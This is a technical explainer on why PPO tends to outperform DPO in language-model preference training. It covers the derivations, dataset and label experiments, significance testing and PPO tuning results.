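# Controlled experiments on why PPO outperforms DPO: preference data, reward model, algorithm and sampling

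## What changes when DPO is replaced by PPO

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in very large amounts of text. Developers then train it to give useful answers. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model.

Preference training uses data in which a person or another language model has compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one. The prompts, response pairs and labels together make up the preference data. The model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for any rule that picks actions. Here, each action is the next token.

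Most training on preference data uses one of two pipelines. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the data to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. The policy then writes its own responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a shorter pipeline, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss. PPO often produces the better policy from the same preference data, but the two pipelines differ in so many parts that comparing their results is not enough to identify the cause.

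### One prompt through both pipelines

For the prompt "Explain to a six-year-old why the sky is blue", the SFT model has written two responses. Response A describes sunlight as a box of crayons in which the blue ones bounce around the most. Response B is a correct paragraph on scattering and wavelength. A labeller prefers A, so A is the preferred response $y_w$ and B is the rejected response $y_l$. The prompt is $x$, and $D$ is the dataset of such triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$.

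In the PPO pipeline this triple first serves to train the reward model. That model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Turning scores into predicted choices takes an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters:

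$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

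where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset.

Responses A and B have now done their work. The policy receives the prompt alone and writes a new response, C, which the reward model scores at, say, 1.4. The aim of this stage is to raise the average score without letting the policy drift too far:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_\pi,\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

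Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, writes $y$ in answer to $x$. $D_\pi$ is the pool of training prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses close to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

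*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) describes how PPO does this token by token. Each token of response C incurs a penalty of $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the SFT model, and the last token also receives the score of 1.4. A value network predicts the total remaining reward from the unfinished response. If it predicts 1.0 at some token and the reward that follows totals 1.3, that token's advantage is 0.3, and PPO makes the token more likely in that context. A negative advantage would make it less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

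DPO skips all of that. For responses A and B, training needs only four numbers, the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the SFT model, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

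For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and, since training began, the log-probability of A has risen from −42 to −40 while that of B has fallen from −60 to −61. The quantity inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss on this pair is about 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start, when the policy and the SFT model were identical. Each update pushes A up and B down without the policy generating any text, and it pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

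### Why theory predicts no difference

The DPO loss follows from the PPO objective in three lines. For any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective is the reference model reweighted towards high reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

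$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The second line is the first one solved for $r$. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would require a sum over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the third line. Substituting the reward difference in the third line into the reward-model loss, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, gives the DPO loss. The term $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ therefore acts as an implicit reward, a score computed directly from the policy and reference probabilities.

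*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this as a theorem. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the network can express the best policy, and optimisation is exact, both pipelines end at the same policy. The paper also argues from information theory that scoring new responses with the reward model cannot create new information about what people prefer, because the reward model learned about human preferences only from the labels that DPO also uses. Any systematic gap must come from an assumption that fails in practice.

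*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which DPO and PPO differ. There are three possible responses. The SFT model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third zero, and the preference data contain one pair, in which the first response beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is divided. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore minimises the loss, although no labeller has seen the third response. The PPO objective excludes this policy because its KL divergence from the SFT model is infinite.

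This construction is a limiting case, since a real language model gives every string a nonzero probability. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, also object that such constructions need labellers who always prefer the same response in a pair, which requires unbounded rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. They show that DPO can fail even without that assumption.

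### Offline, online and on-policy

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. In online training, the policy generates responses during training, and a labeller (a reward model, an AI judge or a person) scores them as they come. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a difference in sampling alone and uses the same loss for both. That would not have been possible with PPO, whose loss needs the policy's own samples by design, but the DPO loss works with responses from any source, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out.

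An on-policy response is one sampled from the current version of the policy. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the distinction between offline and online training. Responses A and B came from the SFT model, so they are on-policy at the first update even though the training is offline. After some hundreds of updates, the policy has changed and they are no longer on-policy. Online training can also use off-policy responses. For example, a PPO run may collect 512 responses at once and train on them 64 at a time, so the later batches come from an older version of the policy than the one being updated.

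Because the DPO loss accepts any pair, one can feed it fresh ones, and the result is online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the procedure in its common form:

1. The current policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The policy takes a step on the DPO loss for that pair.
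5. The updated policy writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

For the sky prompt, responses A and B would be used only to train the reward model, and the policy would learn from its own best and worst attempts. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the reward model with an AI judge, which picks between two responses written by the policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that no gradient flows back through the sampling in this method. Within a single step, the new pair is therefore ordinary data. The reference model can stay fixed throughout, as in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), while the responses change with the policy.

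### Seven parts that change together

| Part | DPO | PPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | none | separate model, trained on the preference data | the same, or an AI judge |
| Responses | fixed pairs | written by the current policy | written by the current policy |
| Prompts | those in the preference data | can include unlabelled extras | can include unlabelled extras |
| Loss | classification of pairs | clipped, advantage-weighted, per token | classification of pairs |
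| Value network | none | yes | none |
| KL penalty | implicit, on the dataset's responses | explicit, on the policy's own responses | implicit, on the policy's own responses |
| Compute | updates on pairs | adds reward-model training, sampling, scoring and the value network | adds sampling and scoring, plus training for any reward model |

Moving from DPO to online DPO thus keeps the same loss and adds no value network, but it changes the source of both the responses and their labels. These two changes are hard to separate because new responses have no labels until something labels them. Moving from online DPO to PPO then changes the loss and the form of the KL penalty, and adds a value network.

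PPO can optionally train on extra prompts, which can be any questions a user might ask because PPO doesn't need a preferred answer to them. Ivison and colleagues compare PPO and DPO on "exactly the same data", meaning the same labelled data and the same prompts, but they note that PPO also trains on additional responses that the policy generates.

The least obvious change in the table is to the KL penalty. KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy, and offline DPO samples none. It can constrain the policy only on responses in the dataset, and Song and colleagues prove that the policy's true KL divergence can still be infinite. Their analysis takes the SFT model as the source of the data and depends on coverage, a bound on the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. To guarantee that DPO reaches the best policy, the bound must hold for every possible policy,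 whereas online reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the SFT model. They also propose HyPO, a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and estimates the KL penalty on unlabelled samples from the policy, so that little else changes.

Ivison and colleagues report that training a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO on about 60,000 prompts took three days, plus roughly ten hours for the reward model. DPO took nine hours on the same dataset. Generating responses takes up more than 95% of PPO's training time.

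Smaller settings that pipeline diagrams leave out also change. In the same work, the DPO runs make three passes over the data with $\beta$ = 0.01, while the standard PPO runs make one pass over the prompts with $\beta$ = 0.05. PPO also gives a large negative reward, such as −10, to any response that hits the length limit before it ends, and DPO has no equivalent penalty.

### The rival explanations

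Tang et al. and Swamy et al. set out as hypotheses most of the candidate explanations for why PPO outperforms DPO. Two more are the change of labeller and the extra compute.

- Wider data coverage: the policy keeps changing as it samples, so PPO trains on a more varied set of responses than a fixed dataset holds.
- Fresh on-policy responses: feedback on what the policy writes now corrects its present mistakes, which feedback on older or borrowed responses can miss.
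- Better generalisation of the reward model: a separate reward model ranks unfamiliar responses more accurately than the implicit reward inside a DPO policy does.
- Easier optimisation: both pipelines may share the same best solution, but gradient descent gets stuck less often on the way to it with PPO.
- Better regularisation to the SFT model: PPO penalises drift on the responses that the policy actually writes, and DPO restrains it only on those in the dataset.
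- Verification being easier to learn than generation: judging a response is a simpler function than writing one, so the data suffice to learn a good judge, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for simple judges.
- Better labels: the reward model or AI judge labels pairs more consistently than the original labellers did, or in a way that lies closer to the final evaluation.
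- More compute: PPO uses more samples, more scoring and sometimes more updates, and DPO would catch up on an equal budget.

Some of these explanations are similar but can be told apart. A fixed dataset containing everything an online run sampled should work just as well if PPO's advantage comes from wider data coverage, but not if it comes from fresh on-policy responses. Better generalisation and easier verification both predict a more accurate reward model, but easier verification also gives a reason for the accuracy, and it implies that the advantage should fade on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one. Better labels is the only explanation that can avoid the information argument of Swamy and colleagues, provided the labels come from an AI judge with knowledge that the preference data never contained.

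### Arms, confounds and interactions

Suppose a baker switches to a new flour and a steam oven in the same week, and the bread improves. The arms of this experiment are the two conditions being compared, old flour in the old oven and new flour in the steam oven. The oven is a confound when judging the flour, because it changed at the same time and could have caused the improvement by itself. Two more arms, each changing only the flour or only the oven, would remove the confound.

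The effects of two changes may not be separable. Suppose tasters give a bakery's old bread 5 out of 10. The bread still scores 5 with only new flour or only a steam oven, but it scores 8 with both. This is an interaction: the effect of the flour depends on the oven, so there is no way to say how many of the three extra points are due to the flour. The same problem can arise when comparing DPO with PPO. Fresh responses may help only when the reward model ranks them correctly, and a better reward model does not help a policy that never receives its scores.

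## Changing only the preference data

Changing only the preference data shows which properties of a preference pair DPO depends on, and how much the data matters compared with the choice between DPO and PPO. It cannot by itself explain why PPO does better, because both algorithms can learn from the same data. Ivison and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO on 14 preference datasets.

The SFT model was Tülu 2 13B, which builds on Meta's Llama 2. They scored every trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories and averaged the six category scores to get the overall figure. The table leaves out the reasoning and coding categories, but the averages include them.

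| Dataset | Source | Pairs | Factuality | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (SFT model) | – | – | 55.4 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | synthetic | 60,908 | 55.3 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | synthetic | 60,908 | 55.6 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | synthetic | 180,099 | 55.3 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
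| HH-RLHF | human | 158,530 | 54.7 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | human | 9,270 | 55.2 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | web | 500,000 | 55.7 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | synthetic | 7,563 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | synthetic | 12,859 | 55.5 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | synthetic | 19,465 | 55.3 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
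| PRM800k | human | 6,949 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | web | 500,000 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | human | 9,686 | 55.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | human | 20,465 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | human | 34,269 | 55.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

Eleven of the 14 runs beat the SFT model, but the median run beats it by only 0.4 points. The large gains are in truthfulness and instruction following, where the best UltraFeedback run adds 12.7 and 8.6 points. Factuality stays within one point of the SFT model's score in every run. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference training on public datasets improves chat ability and style but does little to teach new facts.

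Performance falls most with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare chatbots. Training on its 2024 data lowers the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, perhaps because the volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Safety makes up a sixth of the average, so this drop alone lowers the average by 5.6 points, slightly more than the model's total deficit against the SFT model.

### What a dataset swap bundles

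Replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback changes the prompts, responses, labels and number of pairs at once. *DCRM* (2025), which also keeps DPO fixed, sorts preference datasets by where the responses come from and how the pairs get their labels, but not by prompts or size. Size also affects the amount of training, because every run in the table makes the same number of passes over its data. A run on 500,000 pairs therefore trains on about 72 times as many examples as the run on PRM800k.

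Most comparisons between rows therefore cannot say which ingredient made the difference. A few narrower ones come closer.

The cleanest comparisons concern dataset size. For a later comparison with PPO, Ivison and colleagues cut the three largest of the datasets they reused to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, and trained with DPO again. The average score fell from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange, from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF and from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar. These losses are small, given that the cuts removed between 60% and 88% of the data. StackExchange's truthfulness score fell much more, from 67.4 to 56.2, just below the SFT model's. The gain in truthfulness from the full dataset evidently needed either the extra data or the extra updates, and the design cannot separate the two.

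HelpSteer's average score nearly matches HH-RLHF's, 58.0 against 58.1, with a seventeenth of the pairs. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to HelpSteer's labels. Its annotators scored several aspects of each response separately, and the average of those scores, excluding verbosity, determines which response is preferred. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and each does better in different areas. HH-RLHF leads by 5.3 points in truthfulness, while HelpSteer leads by 2.9 in coding and 2.2 in reasoning. The comparison shows that this result doesn't require a large dataset, but it is much weaker evidence that per-aspect scoring is the reason.

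UltraFeedback allows a closer test because it contains both an overall score and per-aspect scores for the same responses. With the same prompts and number of pairs, choosing pairs by the average per-aspect score gives 61.0, against 60.3 for the overall score. This still changes more than the labels, because UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and a different scoring rule can pick a different pair as well as reverse the label on the same pair. The difference is also small, and the table gives one figure per dataset with no measure of variation between runs.

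### Are labels more important than responses?

Ivison and colleagues claim that the quality of the preference labels matters more than the quality of the responses. Their main evidence is a further experiment with UltraFeedback. They ranked the 17 models that wrote the dataset's responses by average GPT-4 score, from 4.50 for GPT-4 itself down to 2.57 for Falcon-40B-Instruct, and divided them into strong, middle and weak groups. For each group they built 10,000 pairs using only that group's responses, with the highest-scoring response to a prompt as the preferred one and a random lower-scoring response as the rejected one.

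Training on the strong group's responses gave an average of 57.3, the middle group's 58.1 and the weak group's 57.5, so using a stronger group's responses made no consistent difference. This supports the part of the claim about responses. The experiment did not test the part about labels, because GPT-4 scored all three subsets and none had worse labels.

The gap in quality between the two responses in a pair may also have differed between the groups. The weak group's models are further apart in average score than the strong group's, so its pairs probably showed a clearer contrast, which could have made up for the responses' lower quality.

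Ivison and colleagues also split UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts. The fairest comparisons are between subsets of similar size. Training on about 20,000 pairs with prompts from Flan V2, a collection of instruction-following tasks, gave a score of 58.9, while about 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, gave 57.9. Each source was best or joint best in at least one category except the smallest, 811 prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark. Training on that subset left truthfulness at 55.7, slightly below the SFT model. Every source scored below the 61.0 of the full dataset, which is larger and more varied.

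*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of labels directly, in two experiments that keep the same pairs of responses and change only which one is marked as better. In the first, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it with every label reversed instead lowered the average to 63.2. In the second, GPT-4o relabeled pairs in which the larger of two models had written the preferred response, and agreed with 80.5% of the original labels. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the original labels.

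The labels must therefore be mostly correct, but changing about a fifth of them had little effect on the average. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) recommends stricter cleaning that removes pairs in which a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the preferred one. It argues that these inconsistencies can make DPO overfit or become unstable.

### The preferred response or the gap?

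Later work separates the quality of the preferred response from the size of its lead over the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the preferred response. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and used a separate reward model to sort five responses to each prompt into quality tiers. They then varied the preferred and rejected responses one at a time, averaging the results of three training runs for each condition.

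The main measure is AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares the model's answers with a reference model's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. The SFT model had a win rate of 12.7%. On UltraFeedback prompts, moving the preferred response from the low tier to the best raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5% when the rejected response was always the worst. Moving the rejected response from the high tier to the worst raised it only from 33.6% to 36.5% when the preferred response was always the best.

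The first of these comparisons has a confound, since improving the preferred response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the quality gap between them. The wider gap cannot account for most of the result. Changing the preferred response widened the average gap in reward-model score by 4.0 points and added 10.7 to the win rate, while changing the rejected response widened the gap by 5.3 points but added only 2.9 to the win rate.

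Pan and colleagues also built datasets that separate the quality of the preferred responses from the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Better preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points to the win rate when the gaps were nearly equal, and a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical. In a third comparison, a wider gap appears to add 3.0 to 4.6 points, but this result is less useful because the wide-gap datasets also had better preferred responses, although the paper describes preferred quality as constant.

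The experiments of Geng and colleagues seem to support the opposite conclusion. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averages 57.2 on their 11 benchmarks. They took the preferred responses from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which averages 57.5, and the rejected ones from the 1.5B version, which averages 45.8. DPO on these pairs reached 63.4. DPO on the original Tülu 3 preference data reached 63.0 with the same starting model and prompts. The responses in that data came from much larger models, and GPT-4o labeled them.

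The same paper shows the effect more clearly in a toy experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO with the reverse preference lowered it to 1.1, and DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

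DPO can thus train a model to give much better responses than the preferred ones in its training data. So PPO's advantage can't be explained by DPO merely imitating the better response in each pair, which would keep the model from surpassing it.

The mathematics allows for both results. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives a single DPO step for a simplified policy whose log-probability ratio to the reference model is, apart from a normalising term, a weighted sum of response features:

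$$\Delta v = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta v^\top\delta)\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)$$

Here $v$ holds the weights, $\phi$ the features and $\eta$ the learning rate. Whatever the two responses have in common, good or bad, cancels in $\delta$. At the start of training, $\sigma$ is 0.5 for every pair, so the responses affect the step only through their differences.

Pan and colleagues derive where training ends if it runs to the exact minimum of the loss. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution that the preferred responses come from and $\pi_l$ for that of the rejected ones, and assume that the two are drawn independently. The policy at the minimum is then

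$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

If $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, this is $\pi_w$, so the policy can be only as good as the preferred responses. At the smaller values of $\beta$ used in practice, it can be better than them. For example, suppose that half of the reference model's responses are good, as are half of the rejected ones and 60% of the preferred ones. The resulting policy writes good responses 60% of the time with $\beta$ = 1, and about 98% of the time with $\beta$ = 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Real training stops far short of the minimum, but the direction is the same as in the headings experiment.

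In both papers, the gap also stops mattering once it is large enough. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that results improved until the average gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model even made the policy worse. Pan and colleagues may have worked mostly above the equivalent threshold, but they measured gaps in reward-model units, which can't be converted to GPT-4o's scale.

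The remaining disagreement is about how good the preferred response needs to be. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, improving it stopped helping once it matched the starting model's own level. Quality still mattered below that level, where preferred responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a final average of only 59.3. The lower tiers in Pan and colleagues' experiment may also fall below the starting model's level, since UltraFeedback includes responses from much weaker models. That could reconcile the two results, but it is untested because Pan and colleagues give no reward-model score for the starting model's own responses.

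The choice of benchmark explains another part. Averaged over all five benchmarks that Pan and colleagues used, improving the preferred response on UltraFeedback prompts raises the score by 4.4 points and worsening the rejected one raises it by 2.3, a much smaller imbalance than on AlpacaEval 2 alone. But the benchmark cannot explain everything, because the weak Qwen pairs also beat the Tülu 3 data on AlpacaEval 2, by 36.1% to 32.8%.

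Two smaller experiments provide limited evidence. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) compares 2,000 high-quality pairs with 2,000 low-quality ones, where both responses in each pair have the same score. Results on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about a point or less, in opposite directions for the two models tested. With tied scores, however, the labels carry almost no information, so this shows only that good responses do little when the two in a pair don't differ in quality. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) varies the minimum rating gap for including a pair in Direct Nash Optimization, a related method that trains in rounds. Raising the minimum from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate against GPT-4o varied by only 2.4 points. The benefit of clearer pairs may have offset the loss of data,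 or neither may have mattered much.

### How far "data matters most" depends on the datasets

Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as the most important of the factors they varied, ahead of the choice between DPO and PPO. That ranking depends on what they tried, because they compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and the gap between the best and worst results tends to grow with the number of options.

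The best and worst datasets in the table are 9.5 points apart. Without the two Chatbot Arena sets, the range falls to 4.8. If the experiment had covered only Capybara, Orca Pairs and AlpacaFarm with GPT-4 labels, the range would have been 0.3, less than PPO's average lead of 0.7 over DPO, and the choice of algorithm would have looked more important than the choice of data. A fairer measure is the average difference between two datasets picked at random from the table, which is 2.5 points. By that measure, the choice of data still matters more, though by much less than the full range suggests, and a developer already using UltraFeedback may gain little from switching to another dataset in the table.

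A sweep with DPO alone also cannot show whether the datasets would rank in the same order under PPO. PPO uses a dataset's responses only to train the reward model, so weak responses with reliable labels might suit PPO better than DPO, and excellent preferred responses with erratic labels might suit DPO better.

Ivison and colleagues also ran PPO on five of the 14 datasets, and these rank in the same order under both algorithms. Most of them score far enough apart, though, that a modest interaction between dataset and algorithm would not change their order. The other nine, including HelpSteer, have no matching PPO run. HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs were enough to match HH-RLHF under DPO, but it is unknown whether they would also be enough to train an equally useful reward model.

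## Same preference data, different algorithm

The PPO runs on those five datasets also allow a direct comparison of the two algorithms. For each dataset, Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO, and took PPO's prompts from that dataset. The DPO scores for StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar come from the versions cut to 60,908 pairs.

The first two numeric columns give the average scores, and the rest give PPO's score minus DPO's. The table omits factuality, where the two scores never differ by more than 0.7 points.

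| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | PPO lead | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
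| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but coding is the only category where it leads on every dataset. The SFT model scores 45.1 in coding. PPO raises this to 46.4 on average and DPO lowers it to 43.5, so more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO making the model worse. This fits the hypothesis that PPO regularises better because its penalty on the model's own responses protects abilities that the preference data do not cover. But the DPO runs also made three passes over the data, while the PPO runs made one, and this difference in training could explain the coding results equally well.

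The safety lead comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. PPO's safety score there falls only to 79.4, compared with 67.3 for DPO. If the volunteers' labels do favour toxic answers, PPO scores higher here because it learned less from those labels. Without the safety category, DPO would lead on this dataset by 0.9 points.

PPO and DPO score about the same on instruction following overall, but the category combines benchmarks that moved in opposite directions. PPO leads by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tends to do better on AlpacaEval 1, both of which use an AI judge. For the category to end up level, PPO must trail DPO by at least three points on the remaining benchmark, IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses obey instructions such as a minimum length. Ivison and colleagues also report that the PPO models are far more likely to work through a maths problem step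 by step without being shown examples of how to do so, and suggest that this explains the gain in reasoning.

### Is a lead of 0.7 points more than chance?

A paired t-test compares the mean of the five differences with their spread. The differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, with a mean $\bar d$ of 0.68 and a standard deviation $s_d$ of 0.51:

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0$$

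With four degrees of freedom, this gives a p-value of about 0.04 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 1.3 points. The result is fragile, because leaving out Chatbot Arena lowers t to 2.3 and raises p to about 0.11.

Ivison and colleagues call PPO's lead over DPO significant, citing a two-tailed paired t-test with p below 0.05, but they do not state which scores they paired. Pairing the five dataset averages reproduces their result, while pairing all 30 category scores gives a t of about 1.1 and p near 0.3, so they probably used the averages.

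The test therefore addresses whether PPO would also lead on other datasets like these five. It cannot show how stable the lead is on any one dataset. Training seeds, the random choices that make two runs with identical settings end differently, also affect the five differences, but the test cannot separate their effect from real differences between the datasets.

The PPO set-up that scores 62.2 on UltraFeedback in the main comparison scores 61.7 in an appendix on training speed. If the appendix score comes from a second run, chance alone can move a score by half a point, which is enough to reverse the leads on HH-RLHF and Nectar.

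One further comparison supports PPO. Ivison and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and PPO scored 64.9 to DPO's 64.1. (Their text says that DPO did better, but their table shows the reverse.)

If a poorly chosen setting held DPO back on every dataset, PPO's lead would look as consistent as a real advantage. No significance test could distinguish the two, even with many more runs.

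### How tuning changes the winner

Xu and colleagues show how much such settings can matter. They compared PPO with DPO on dialogue and on programming problems, and added three techniques to PPO one after another:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The size of an update then no longer depends on the scale of the reward.
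- Large batches average each update over more responses, which makes it less noisy. The untuned version uses a batch size of 64, and the default for the tuned version is 512.
- A moving-average reference model slowly follows the policy instead of staying fixed at the SFT model. After each update, its parameters become $\alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$, with $\alpha$ close to one.

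The dialogue runs use Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF. An OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training scores the results. The programming runs use Code Llama 34B and APPS, a set of problems at three levels of difficulty. The APPS figures give the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves.

| Training | HH-RLHF | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
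|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Untuned PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

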